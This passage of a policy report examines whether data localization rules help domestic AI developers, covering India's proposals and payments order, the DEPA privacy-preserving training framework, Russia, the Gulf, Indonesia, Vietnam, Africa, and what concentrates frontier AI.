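| Documentation | Record where training data came from, and publish assessments of high-risk uses |
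| Contributions | Choose from a menu that includes training models for Indian needs, paying towards Indian research, giving data or computing to public data trusts, and supporting laboratories or university courses |

The full duties would apply only to companies that met certain thresholds, such as having many Indian users, earning substantial revenue from services built on Indian data, or using the data to train general-purpose models. Start-ups, research institutions and companies developing "sovereign" models would have lighter duties. This would reverse the usual pattern, in which compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. Companies that chose to use certified computing facilities in India would also face fewer audits, and those that met their obligations would qualify for government datasets and contracts.

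Keeping copies would cost a frontier developer very little. At four bytes a token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, which cost roughly $1,200 a month to store at $20 a terabyte. If "derived artefacts" include model weights, a trillion-parameter model would add about two terabytes. Developers would worry more about thieves or officials gaining access to the copied weights than about the storage cost. The Economic Survey would restrict the export of model weights only in narrow, high-risk cases, but it leaves unclear whether the copying duty would cover weights.

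Traceability could be much more expensive. A regulator might find that a developer had trained on Indian records unlawfully and order it to retrain the model. No method reliably removes the influence of one person's records from a large model without retraining it, and retraining a frontier model could cost billions of dollars. Developers might leave Indian records out of training altogether, and their models would then serve Indians less well.

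The economists want to introduce the main data duties through rules under the 2023 Act, but the Act exempts most personal data that people have published about themselves, and rules made under it presumably can't cover what it excludes. The rules would therefore affect chatbot conversations and customer records much more than the web pages that make up most of a pre-training corpus.

The contributions wouldn't pay for a frontier model, and the Survey doesn't propose them for that purpose. It sets no rate, but if foreign companies earned $2 billion a year from services built on Indian data and contributed 3%, the resulting $60 million a year would take 55 years to reach the $3.3 billion estimated earlier for a frontier training run. A year's contributions would still pay for quite a few small models, which the Survey advises India to build for particular uses, preferably on open-weight foundations.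 It describes the cost of closing the gap with the frontier as prohibitive, since India lacks money, advanced chips and private research.

### What the payments order did for Indian companies

India's payments order is the best available test of whether localization helps domestic firms, but no study has isolated its effect. The central bank enforced the order in 2021 by stopping American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from signing up new customers in India because they hadn't complied. Existing cards kept working, and the bank lifted all three bans by August 2022, once the companies had moved their data.

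RBL Bank, which had issued only Mastercard credit cards, responded to the Mastercard ban by signing with Visa, so at least some of the lost business went to another American company, one that had complied in time. India's own card network, RuPay, has also grown, but the government promoted it heavily in other ways. It issued RuPay cards with hundreds of millions of basic bank accounts, and since 2022 only RuPay credit cards have worked with the country's instant payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI).

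Localization didn't create UPI, India's very successful digital payment system. A company owned by banks launched it in 2016, two years before the storage order. Any licensed app can connect to it, which lets customers of different banks and apps pay one another. In 2025 PhonePe, which Walmart controls, handled about 46% of UPI payments and Google Pay about 36%. Those two shares alone contribute about 3,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. After seven years of compulsory storage in India, the market was neither led by Indian-owned apps nor particularly competitive.

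The order might still have helped some lesser-known companies. Moving the records must have created some work for data-centre operators and local technical staff. Indian payment companies could also comply more easily, since most of their data was already in India.

The payments experience suggests that a large foreign company will store its data in India if the market is valuable enough, but this doesn't give Indian rivals access to the data. Google can use its payment records to train a fraud model in India, subject to privacy law, and the order doesn't require it to share them with an Indian start-up. The central bank's innovation hub has built an AI tool, MuleHunter, that finds accounts criminals use to move money. It relies on cooperation from Indian banks, which would have had the necessary records even without a localization rule.

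### What Indian developers have built

Sarvam, a Bengaluru company founded in 2023, is the best-known Indian developer of language models. Its Sarvam-1, released in October 2024, had 2 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens in ten Indian languages. Because the web has too little good text in most of these languages, the company generated much of the training data with other models. In May 2025 it released Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model made by fine-tuning an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

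The government chose Sarvam in April 2025 to build a "sovereign" model from scratch, and gave it six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips with a subsidy of about 990 million rupees ($11 million). In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It trained the smaller one on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly as much text as a large foreign model uses.

Six months on those chips comes to 17.9 million chip-hours, which would cost $36 million at $2 an hour. A frontier run in late 2026 would take about 1.65 billion chip-hours on the same kind of chip, or 92 times as many. The government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has assembled a pool of about 38,000 chips for developers to rent cheaply. Even if they were all H100s in one place, the run would take five years.

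BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has received more public money, about 9.9 billion rupees ($110 million). Its Param2 model has 17 billion parameters and covers 22 Indian languages. The Economic Survey also mentions Bhashini and AI4Bharat, public projects that help people use digital services by speaking their own language. These projects do useful work in languages that foreign developers have neglected, and none of them depended on a law keeping data in the country.

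Localization may help these developers more with sales. In 2025 the agency that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system, agreed to use Sarvam's models on its own isolated machines, so that no citizen's data leaves the agency's control. A foreign company that insisted on running its model in its own cloud couldn't have met that condition, but any developer willing to hand over its model's parameters could have met it, including one that publishes them for free.

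The Survey identifies a different weakness in India's data supply. It cites World Bank figures showing that only 2% of the world's start-ups that curate training data are in India, compared with 40% in the United States. India has plenty of raw records, but someone has to digitize, clean and label them before a model can learn much from them. A law that keeps a Chennai hospital's files in India does not make them any more usable for training.

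### A data-centre boom for foreign customers

If the Srikrishna committee was right, more computers in India should have led to more Indian AI. Computing capacity in India is growing. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 study by Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon, counts more than $300 billion in investment commitments over the previous year and projects that operating data-centre capacity will at least triple in three years. ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026) puts the commitments of Google, Microsoft and Amazon at $80.5 billion.

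Tiwari and Goujon attribute the boom mainly to a 20-year tax holiday, along with state governments' help on land, power and duties. Building is also cheap, with Mumbai's costs the second lowest among major data-centre hubs, after Shanghai's. The tax holiday is almost the opposite of a localization rule, since it applies to foreign companies serving customers outside India. They pay normal corporate tax on what they earn from Indian customers, according to GRI Institute's *The Tax Holiday Fuelling India's Data Centre Super Cycle*. An article from the research institute IMPRI adds that Google would get no holiday for a data centre it owned. To qualify, it has to rent capacity from an approved Indian-owned operator and sell through an Indian reseller. These conditions guarantee business for Indian operators and resellers, but they don't require anyone to support an Indian AI developer.

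State subsidies for data centres are large compared with what India spends on AI. *Why Aren't the Data Centres Paying Us?* (Chavaly, 2026) lists state offers that include a discount of one rupee per unit of electricity for 20 years. A site drawing a constant gigawatt would use 8.76 billion units a year, so the discount would be worth 175 billion rupees over that period. The IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget is about 104 billion rupees.

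Rhodium Group describes India's existing computing capacity as "severely underutilized" even at subsidized rates. Tiwari and Goujon expect the new data centres to serve mainly foreign customers, possibly including Chinese developers who can't get enough advanced chips at home. They also conclude that India's attempts to build frontier models from scratch have met serious obstacles, which makes Chinese open-weight models attractive as a starting point.

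That finding seems to contradict a simulation in the Economic Survey, in which a shortage of chips is the main obstacle. The Survey modelled data-centre operators over 40 quarters, each of which needed finance, chips and a grid connection before it could expand. Demand grew by 24% a year in the baseline and 32% in a version with easier credit. In both, the longest queue was for chips. But the Survey assumed strong demand from the start and presented the simulation as a stress test, not a forecast. A country can also have idle chips and a shortage at once, because small scattered clusters may go unused while a developer who needs 50,000 of the newest chips in one building can't find them.

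Rhodium Group describes India's localization measures as partly an attempt to raise domestic demand. The measures might put some of the idle machines to use, though the banks that rent them may well run American models on them.

### Sending the model to the data

On 30 October 2026, the electronics and IT ministry launched a different approach in a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training, which it wrote with iSPIRT, a technology think tank. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) reports that the ministry and iSPIRT blame a "data deadlock" for keeping useful data from developers. Hospitals and banks worry about privacy and business risks, have no trusted way to share data, and often conclude that sharing isn't worth the trouble. The handbook lists four barriers, and data exports aren't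 among them. The ministry and iSPIRT also warn that without a solution the market will become more concentrated in favour of large companies.

Under the draft, a developer would train on an institution's data in roughly these steps:

1. A hospital, bank or public agency describes its dataset on an exchange platform.
2. A developer agrees to an electronic contract that computers can read, setting out what it may use the data for and on what terms.
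3. The developer sends its model into a secure computing environment, where the model trains on the data without the developer seeing the raw records.
4. The training method adds random noise to protect individuals, and the system logs the permissions and the use of the data for auditors.

The noise follows the rules of differential privacy. Suppose D and D′ are two versions of a hospital's dataset that differ only in whether they include one patient. A training method M satisfies the definition if, for any set S of possible models,

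P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the finished model about whether a particular patient was in the data. Including the patient can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely when ε is 0.1, and about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1. Each new training run on the same records reveals a little more, and in the simplest accounting the values of ε add up. A hospital that caps the total at 2 can allow only four runs at 0.5 each.

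That budget matters for competition. If a hospital can allow only a few runs, it may give them to whoever pays most, and a frontier developer can easily outbid a start-up. The noise also does more harm to models trained on small datasets, such as records of rare diseases. The handbook is still a draft, and Abrar (2026) reports in *India's DEPA Framework* that pilots in finance and healthcare, and ideas for paying those who supply data, are still at the planning stage.

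iSPIRT's *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*, written by DEPA's co-developers, answers critics who point out that Finland and Britain already run secure facilities for sensitive data. It accepts that the components are old but argues that common rules would make them much cheaper to use. It cites a brain-tumour study led by Penn Medicine, in which 71 institutions spent years negotiating agreements and connecting their systems. If standard contracts shortened that work, small developers would benefit most, because they can least afford the lawyers.

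Other critics want individuals to consent before anyone trains on their records. iSPIRT answers with a 2004 Canadian stroke registry where staff asked every patient for permission. Among patients who consented, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who didn't, so a model trained only on the first group would badly underestimate the danger of a stroke. This bias is a reason not to rely on consent alone, but it doesn't establish when a hospital may skip consent under the 2023 Act.

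The DEPA framework wouldn't reserve Indian data for Indian developers. At the handbook's launch, Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, said the framework allows collaboration across borders (Business Standard, *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training*, 2026). A foreign developer might therefore train a model on Indian hospital records and, if the contract allowed it, take the model abroad. India would get payment or better medical models in return, but the leading AI companies could also become stronger.

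The government is also considering a trial at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad of data trusts for particular industries, according to IANS's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). A trust could charge small Indian developers less than it charges Google, or set aside part of each hospital's privacy budget for them. Such rules would favour domestic developers more directly than requiring hospitals to keep their servers in India.

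## What has localization done for AI in Russia, the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Africa?

None of the countries in this section has a frontier developer, whether its data rules are strict or loose. Russia has the strictest rules and fell further behind once sanctions cut off its supply of chips. The United Arab Emirates trained its best-known model on public text and rented American computers. Indonesia loosened its storage rule, Vietnam tightened its own, and both are getting more data centres. In poorer countries the main effect is probably higher costs for local companies, though cost estimates leave out some of African governments' reasons for wanting control over data.

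### Russia's storage rule and its new AI law

Companies have had to store Russian citizens' personal data in Russian databases since 1 September 2015, though they could also keep a copy abroad. That date was the last of three deadlines described in Hunton's *Deadline for compliance with Russian localization law set for September 1, 2015*. Enforcement was uneven. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for refusing to comply, while Facebook and Twitter also refused but paid only small fines. The government blocked those two in 2022 over the war in Ukraine.

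Russia's tighter data localization law took effect on 1 July 2025. Smakova explains in *A Law Tightening the Requirements for The Localization of Personal Data* (2025) that the old law required companies to use Russian databases when collecting personal data, while the new one forbids them to use foreign databases at that stage. A company therefore breaks the law if its chatbot saves a Russian user's messages straight to a server in Virginia, even if the company keeps a copy in Moscow. The law doesn't expressly ban sending the data abroad afterwards, although some members of parliament called it a complete ban. The law firm EPAM (2025) warned that a broad reading could outlaw mirror databases abroad. The largest fine is 6 million rubles for a first violation and 18 million for a repeat, or about $75,000 and $225,000 at 80 rubles to the dollar.

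A company can still send data it has collected in Russia abroad under a separate transfer rule. It notifies the regulator, Roskomnadzor, and can begin the transfer at once if the destination is on the list of adequate countries. Otherwise it waits ten business days, according to AEB's *Cross border transfer of personal data in Russia*.

A law that President Putin signed in July 2026 goes further for AI. It creates two categories of large model, "sovereign" and "national", which qualify for state support. Both kinds must process requests and store data in data centres in Russia owned by Russian companies (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). A sovereign model can contain only Russian components, while a national one can also use openly licensed foreign components. From March 2027 the government can reserve certain uses for these models,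 most likely starting with state information systems, though many existing systems have until September 2032 to switch. The law doesn't ban foreign models for other uses.

One provision of Russia's AI law covers access to data as well as its location, giving supported developers a right to the data they need for training, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). India's payments order gave Indian developers no such right. The provision's effect depends largely on whose data the government opens and to whom. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), Natalya Kasperskaya, who lobbies for Russia's software industry, argues that the law will cement the dominance of Yandex, the country's largest search company, and Sber, its largest bank.

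### Where Yandex's and Sber's models stand

Until recently Yandex built its main models on Chinese ones. Training took about a tenth of the time when it started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen instead of random numbers, according to Yandex documentation quoted by bne IntelliNews. In September 2026 the company released Alice AI Foundation LLM, which it had trained from scratch, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в опенсорс свою новую ИИ-модель, обученную с нуля* (2026). The model has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

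Based on those figures, at six operations per active parameter per token, training took roughly 3.2 × 10²³ operations. That is less computing than went into Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet, and about 1/1,500 of what went into the biggest models of late 2025. Yandex evidently had plenty of text but was short of computing power.

Sber's model is bigger, with 432 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active, according to the company's own description, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*. It averages 60.1 across 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025. It leads on some Russian-language tests, scoring 81.0 against 78.3 on one set of factual questions. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on a computer's command line, it scores 13.5 against 29.2. By these results, Sber has only come close to a model that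 Chinese developers have since replaced. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sber executive, conceded that the models Sber offers to friendly countries would at first be "not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek" in some areas, according to *Russia says its AI lacks the brains but excels at traditional values*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

Russian customers also use a lot of foreign AI. Yandex's own models processed 54% of the tokens on its business platform in the first half of 2026, Qwen 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and an open-weight OpenAI model 7.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Some of Yandex's 54% must have come from models built on Qwen's weights. The storage rule does no more than Europe's transfer rules to keep out open-weight models.

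### Sanctions and emigration

Any effect of the storage rule on Russian AI, good or bad, should have begun to appear between 2015 and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia was not far behind at the end of that period. In June 2022 Yandex released YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model it had trained on 800 Nvidia A100 chips, when few models of that size were openly available. The larger gap opened afterwards, so the rule alone can't explain it.

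The United States restricted sales of the A100 and its successors to Russia that same year. Importers found ways around the restrictions for a while, but bne IntelliNews reports that this grey market shrank from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. It estimates Russian companies' combined AI hardware budgets at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, compared with at least $635 billion in capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The American figure includes buildings and ordinary servers, but it is more than 250 times larger, so the gap would still be large without them. Around Moscow, utilities are also refusing to connect new data centres to the grid.

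Many of Russia's engineers left as well. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, points to Nebius, a company Yandex's founder set up in the Netherlands that signed a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing. Kiselev blames weak property rights and courts more than any technical shortage. Shares in the social network VK lost more than 80% of their value in five years despite state support and little competition, which weakens the case for protection.

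The Indian think tank Gateway House draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. It argues that sanctions made Russia self-reliant and cites GigaChat and YandexGPT as proof. The argument has some force for Sber. It was weak for Yandex while the company was building on Qwen, and the model Yandex has trained from scratch is small by current standards. Even if the argument is right, it credits sanctions and the departure of Western suppliers, not the storage rule, which had been in force for years before them.

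### Data embassies in the Gulf

A data embassy is a set of servers that stand in one country but fall under the law of another. Estonia, which had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, agreed to open the first one in Luxembourg in 2017. It holds copies of the population, land and pension registers so that the Estonian government can keep working if it loses control of its territory. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that places data stored by foreign customers in its data centres under the law of their home countries.

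Saudi Arabia proposed a broader version in April 2025, in a draft Global AI Hub Law. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* says the aim is to attract foreign governments and companies to develop and host technology in the kingdom. The draft has three types of hub, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). Roughly, a foreign government could run its own data centre there, a company could run one under an agreement with that government, or a Saudi provider could host customers' data under a foreign country's law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reports that the government has not enacted the draft. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists a series of other AI and data policies that Saudi regulators have issued in 2026.

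Data embassies would help with some foreign data laws but not others. A German hospital that sends records to Riyadh has to check whether Saudi law would undermine its contractual safeguards, and a data embassy under German law could make that check easier to pass. It wouldn't help an Indian bank, because India's payments order requires the data to be stored in India, regardless of which law governs a server abroad. If an American company ran the data embassy, US authorities could still demand the data under the CLOUD Act.

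### What brought AI investment to the Gulf

The timing suggests that Saudi Arabia didn't need the hub law to attract chips. Some analysts had expected embassy status to help the kingdom obtain processors that the United States restricted. In May 2025, a month after the draft law came out, Nvidia agreed to send 18,000 advanced chips to a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, Computer Weekly reported. The deal followed Washington's decision to scrap a planned limit on chip exports.

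The 18,000 chips would take about two years to complete the $3.3 billion training run estimated earlier, if each were five times as fast as the older chips in that estimate. The longer-term plan is for several hundred thousand chips, and 300,000 could finish the run in under seven weeks. A Saudi developer could then have enough computing power to train a frontier model, but it would still need researchers, and the Saudi company might prefer to rent the chips to foreign developers.

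Data rules are a minor part of Saudi Arabia's offer to AI companies. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) lists the attractions in its title, and the experts in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Looks to Expand AI Base, Lead Data and Space Economy* (2026) credit investment in data centres and partnerships with global companies. The kingdom had also relaxed its data rules before the boom, in September 2023, when it stopped requiring official approval for each transfer of personal data abroad.

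Localization may have had some effect on ordinary cloud services. Saudi rules still require sensitive government data to stay in the country, which gives Amazon a reason to open a site there instead of serving Saudi ministries from Bahrain. Its first Saudi cloud region was due to open in December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). Amazon and Humain, the state-owned company that bought the Nvidia chips, will also provide up to 50 megawatts of AI capacity by 2028.

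The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in the region in developing its own models. In September 2023, a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which was then among the best open-weight models in the world but has since fallen well behind the leaders. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly public web text, using up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. This took money, researchers and access to American computing power. The country's privacy law allows data to be transferred abroad under certain conditions, and its strict rule on health records has no obvious connection with a model like this.

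Abu Dhabi is building a campus planned at five gigawatts, and OpenAI is to use one gigawatt of it. Cheap energy, state capital and American permission to import chips explain the project much better than a local storage rule could, since most of the users will be abroad.

### Indonesia and Vietnam

Indonesia and Vietnam come closer to a controlled comparison, because neither faces sanctions like Russia's or has the Gulf's oil wealth. A 2012 Indonesian regulation required companies that provided electronic services to the public to put their data centres in the country. The government replaced it in October 2019, and private companies can now generally store data abroad if the authorities can still access it. Public bodies must normally keep their data in Indonesia, and banks follow separate rules.

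Google opened a cloud region in Jakarta in 2020, Amazon in 2021 and Microsoft in 2025. Google and Amazon had announced their plans before Indonesia loosened its localization rule, and Alibaba opened its first Indonesian data centre in 2018. This timing suggests that an economy of 280 million people attracts cloud companies under either the stricter or the looser rule, so the later openings are weak evidence that loosening it attracted investors.

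Vietnam's localization rule at first worked more as a threat than a requirement for foreign companies. Under a 2022 decree, domestic companies have to store certain user data in Vietnam, but foreign companies have to do so only if the authorities order it after a violation. *Data Localization* (Medine 2024), a working paper from the Center for Global Development, cites a *Washington Post* report that officials privately told Meta it would have to localize data only if it broke content laws. Meta tightened its content controls, so the rule gave the government influence over Facebook without necessarily bringing any servers to Vietnam.

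Vietnam's newer rules are stricter. A Data Law in force since July 2025 puts exports of "core" and "important" data under government oversight. A privacy law followed in January 2026, with fines of up to 5% of the previous year's revenue for unlawful transfers. Viettel, a telecommunications company owned by the defence ministry, began work in April 2025 on a 140-megawatt data centre near Ho Chi Minh City. Vietnam also opened data centres to full foreign ownership in 2024, which complicates the comparison, and the stricter rules are too recent to explain projects that companies planned years ago.

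Local models in Indonesia and Vietnam don't reflect the difference in the two countries' localization rules. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, from the telecommunications company Indosat and the technology group GoTo, adapts open-weight models from Meta and Google. The Vietnamese laboratory VinAI trained PhoGPT from scratch in 2023, but it had only 3.7 billion parameters. Vietnam's localization rules did not prevent the American chip designer Qualcomm from buying VinAI's generative AI division in 2025.

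Estimates of the economic damage from localization vary too much to settle the question. Medine cites one estimate that localization costs Indonesia 0.5% of its GDP. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, from ITIF, an American think tank that campaigns against data restrictions, cites a study in which output "fell" by 7.8% in Indonesia and 9.1% in South Africa between 2013 and 2018. Both economies grew in those years, so the figures must be modelled losses relative to a world without the restrictions. South Africa's losses in output and productivity and its rise in prices are each about 1.2 times Indonesia's, which suggests that the study multiplied a score for each country by fixed coefficients and did not measure what happened to Indonesian companies.

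### The Asia-Pacific modelling of June 2026

Oxford Economics, a British forecasting firm, has modelled sovereign AI policies across the Asia-Pacific region. The AI Adoption Initiative, which describes itself as a community of AI policy experts, commissioned the work. According to Computer Weekly's *Strict sovereign AI policies could cost APAC economies billions*, the model sorts policies into five levels. The mildest keeps access to global cloud companies and requires data residency only for a few very sensitive uses. The strictest requires domestic ownership of everything from the data centres to the models. The analysis excludes China because few neighbours could reproduce its scale.

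In the strictest case, Japan would pay an extra $149.7 billion between 2025 and 2035 for data centres, chips and worker training, and India would pay $102.5 billion. Japan's cost would be roughly $14 billion a year, or about a third of 1% of its economy. In the model, companies would also adopt AI three to five years later, costing Japan another $58.2 billion in lost productivity.

Neither figure measures the cost of a data localization law. Amazon and OpenAI can comply with a rule like India's payments order by installing chips locally, whereas the strictest level in the model would shut them out regardless. The delay of three to five years also looks long, because the best open-weight models trail the leaders by months and any domestic company can download them, though shortages of chips and skilled staff could still slow adoption that much. The mildest level is closer to most real storage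 rules, and Oxford Economics' own managing director recommends roughly that kind of policy.

### Does localization tax the poor?

Medine argues that local storage works like a tax on poor customers. A company that rents cloud computing pays for what it uses, while one that owns its servers has to buy enough for its busiest hour and leave most of them idle at night. Suppose a bank earns $3 a year from a poor customer's account and spends $2.50 on it, including 50 cents for computing. If the bank has to own its servers and needs four times its average capacity at the busiest hour, then at the same price per server, computing costs $2 and the account costs $4. The bank then has to raise its fees or drop the customer.

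A second part of the argument is that companies facing many such laws will comply first in the most profitable countries and only later in small, poor ones. ITIF adds that requiring local processing takes up scarce African data-centre capacity that local companies need for other purposes. Medine also warns that if a country keeps its data out of international training sets, the resulting models may suit it poorly.

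The paper doesn't estimate the size of the tax, and its case studies come from a bank, a financial technology company and a cloud provider, all of which have an interest in open data flows. The bank, South Africa's TymeBank, has 8.3 million customers and depends on the cloud to keep accounts cheap. But Amazon and Microsoft have cloud regions in South Africa, so the bank could probably keep renting computing power from them under a local storage rule. The argument is much stronger for Malawi, which has no cloud region from either company. A clinic there could still run a small open-weight model on its own machine, at least for simple tasks.

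### The African case for keeping data at home

African governments that favour local storage talk about control more than cost. In 2021, Senegal's president ordered ministries to move their data to a new national data centre to secure the country's "digital sovereignty". The centre was built with Chinese finance and Huawei's technology. Nigeria has required local hosting of government and subscriber data since 2013, under guidelines meant to build up its technology industry. In world trade talks on data flows, it has proposed exceptions for developing countries. A landlocked country such as Rwanda also has a practical reason to keep backups at home, since its internet cables run through its neighbours.

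Some scholars see dependence on foreign AI as a harm in itself. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in 2020 that AI from Western companies suits African problems poorly, discourages local products and leaves the continent relying on foreign software and infrastructure. If foreign companies train on African data and sell the results back, the country that supplied the data may receive little of the profit. A rule requiring local storage could give its government some leverage. Nigeria, with over 200 million people, might get payment or local investment in return for access to its data, but a small country has far less to bargain with.

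As Senegal's choice of supplier shows, a data centre at home can still depend on foreign equipment and loans, which weakens the argument. Another objection is that local storage helps governments spy on their own citizens. Medine reports that the African digital-rights group CIPESA considers this a plausible motive for some of the laws, most of which came without a clear explanation.

The African Union takes a middle position. In its 2022 Data Policy Framework, it supports the flow of data across the continent and asks governments to weigh the costs and benefits of localization before imposing it. A single data territory would suit African developers much better than 55 separate ones, for the same reason that free movement of data within the EU helps Mistral. A single territory is still a distant prospect, since the union's data protection convention took effect in June 2023 without Nigeria,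 South Africa, Kenya, Egypt or Ethiopia.

African developers have so far built small models because they lack text in many languages and chips for training. InkubaLM, from the South African company Lelapa AI, covers five African languages and has 0.4 billion parameters. Nigeria's government-backed N-ATLaS is adapted from one of Meta's Llama models. Requiring data to be stored locally would not give either developer more text, but public funding to record and transcribe speech might.

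### The countries compared

Market size in the table is approximate GDP in 2024.

| Country | Main rule | Strictness | Market size | Domestic models | Main confounding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | First storage of citizens' data at home | High; tighter since 2025 | $2.2 trillion | GigaChat, Alice AI | Sanctions and emigration |
| Saudi Arabia | Conditional transfers; sensitive state data at home | Medium; looser since 2023 | $1.2 trillion | ALLaM | State capital and US chip policy |
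| United Arab Emirates | Conditional transfers; health data mostly at home | Medium | $0.5 trillion | Falcon, Jais | State capital, energy and US chip policy |
| Indonesia | Public bodies' data at home; private data mostly free | Medium; looser since 2019 | $1.4 trillion | Sahabat-AI | Large market |
| Vietnam | Some user data at home; review of sensitive exports | High; tighter since 2025 | $0.5 trillion | PhoGPT | New rules; foreign-ownership reform |
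| Nigeria | Government and subscriber data at home | High on paper | $0.2 trillion | N-ATLaS | Scarce power and capital |

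## Would freer data flows make frontier AI less concentrated?

Freer data flows would probably leave frontier AI about as concentrated as it is now. The main causes of concentration are the cost of computing, scarce researchers, access to capital, large user bases and control of cloud services, and none of these depends much on whether a hospital or bank may send its records abroad. Freer flows might even help the leaders slightly, because they have customers in the most countries and so have the most data to combine. Giving smaller developers computing power, or access to data the leaders hold, would address the causes more directly.

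### What concentrates frontier AI when data can move

A frontier model costs billions of dollars to train but almost nothing to copy. If the training run costs $3.3 billion, the estimate used earlier for late 2026, a developer with a billion users spends $3.30 per user on it, while one with 50 million users spends $66. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that such costs push the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They also expected intense competition behind the frontier, and that prediction has held up well. At the frontier, three American companies now compete for the lead, more rivalry than a natural monopoly would normally allow.

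New companies can raise money, but few raise enough to reach the frontier. As evidence that capital is available, Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, cite what five independent developers had raised by March 2024: $5 billion for Anthropic, $641 million for Aleph Alpha, $553 million for Mistral, $435 million for Cohere and $321 million for AI21 Labs. Of the five, only Anthropic has reached the frontier, and it had raised nearly eight times as much as the next company. Investors also give more to companies that are already doing well, so funding may not fully explain the difference.

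*Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) describes how large AI companies' advantages reinforce one another. A company with more computing power can train on more data, which makes its model better and attracts more users. Those users' questions and corrections then help it train the next model. Computing is also cheaper for the largest companies, because they own their data centres or negotiate discounts, while start-ups pay retail prices.

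### Who can train a leading model from scratch

Marty and Warin are mainly concerned with the capacity to train a leading model from scratch instead of adapting someone else's. They cite a survey by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, who found AI data centres in only 33 countries, 24 of which had facilities suitable for training large models. Of 132 major clusters, 27 were in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. Counting clusters makes computing power look more evenly spread than it is. The United States had a fifth of the clusters but, by Epoch AI's estimate, about three-quarters of cluster performance.

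Marty and Warin rank data and computing above talent, which fits China's experience poorly. DeepSeek and Moonshot started with good researchers and little data of their own. Marty and Warin discuss DeepSeek, though they mistakenly call it fictitious, and cite its reported training cost of about $6 million, against $80 million to $100 million for models of similar ability. The $6 million covers only the final training run, not the research and experiments before it.

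More efficient training methods may not weaken the leading AI companies, because those companies can adopt the same methods and train larger models. If a new technique cuts the cost of training a given model to a tenth, a company spending $6 million gets what used to cost $60 million, and one spending $3.3 billion gets what used to cost $33 billion. The larger company still has 550 times as much effective computing power. The technique helps the smaller company most if its customers only need a model of a certain quality.

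Abbott and Marar, who work at the free-market Mercatus Center, reply that data isn't scarce enough to keep newcomers out. Developers can copy public web pages, download open datasets, license archives or buy from data brokers, and an owner can sell the same data to many customers. Synthetic data may also help companies that don't yet have users to learn from, as PYMNTS's *Synthetic Data, Network Effects, and the Future of Competition* (2025) also argues. Abbott and Marar's best evidence is OpenAI, which took the lead although Google and Meta had far more user data.

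They also note that 17 laboratories had surpassed GPT-4 by November 2024. GPT-4 was 20 months old by then, so this is better evidence that followers catch up with old models than that they reach the frontier. The market OpenAI won is also concentrated. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use, Google's Gemini 14.6% and Microsoft's Copilot 12.6%. Those three shares alone add about 4,130 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

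Abbott (2026) points out in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. But this drop applies to using an older level of ability, and Abbott agrees that training a frontier model still takes heavy investment.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a barrier to entry. Abbott and Marar count an entry cost as a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than government intervention would. By that test, the billions needed for computing may not be a barrier. They could accept that very few companies can afford frontier training and still see no reason for regulators to act.

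### How much difference data rules could make

Data localization laws matter little to concentration on either view. If Abbott and Marar are right, developers can already get enough data. If Marty and Warin are right, the most valuable data includes search logs, social media posts and users' corrections, which large companies keep for themselves. Freer data flows would let Google send French search queries to California, which it can mostly do already, but wouldn't require it to share them with Mistral.

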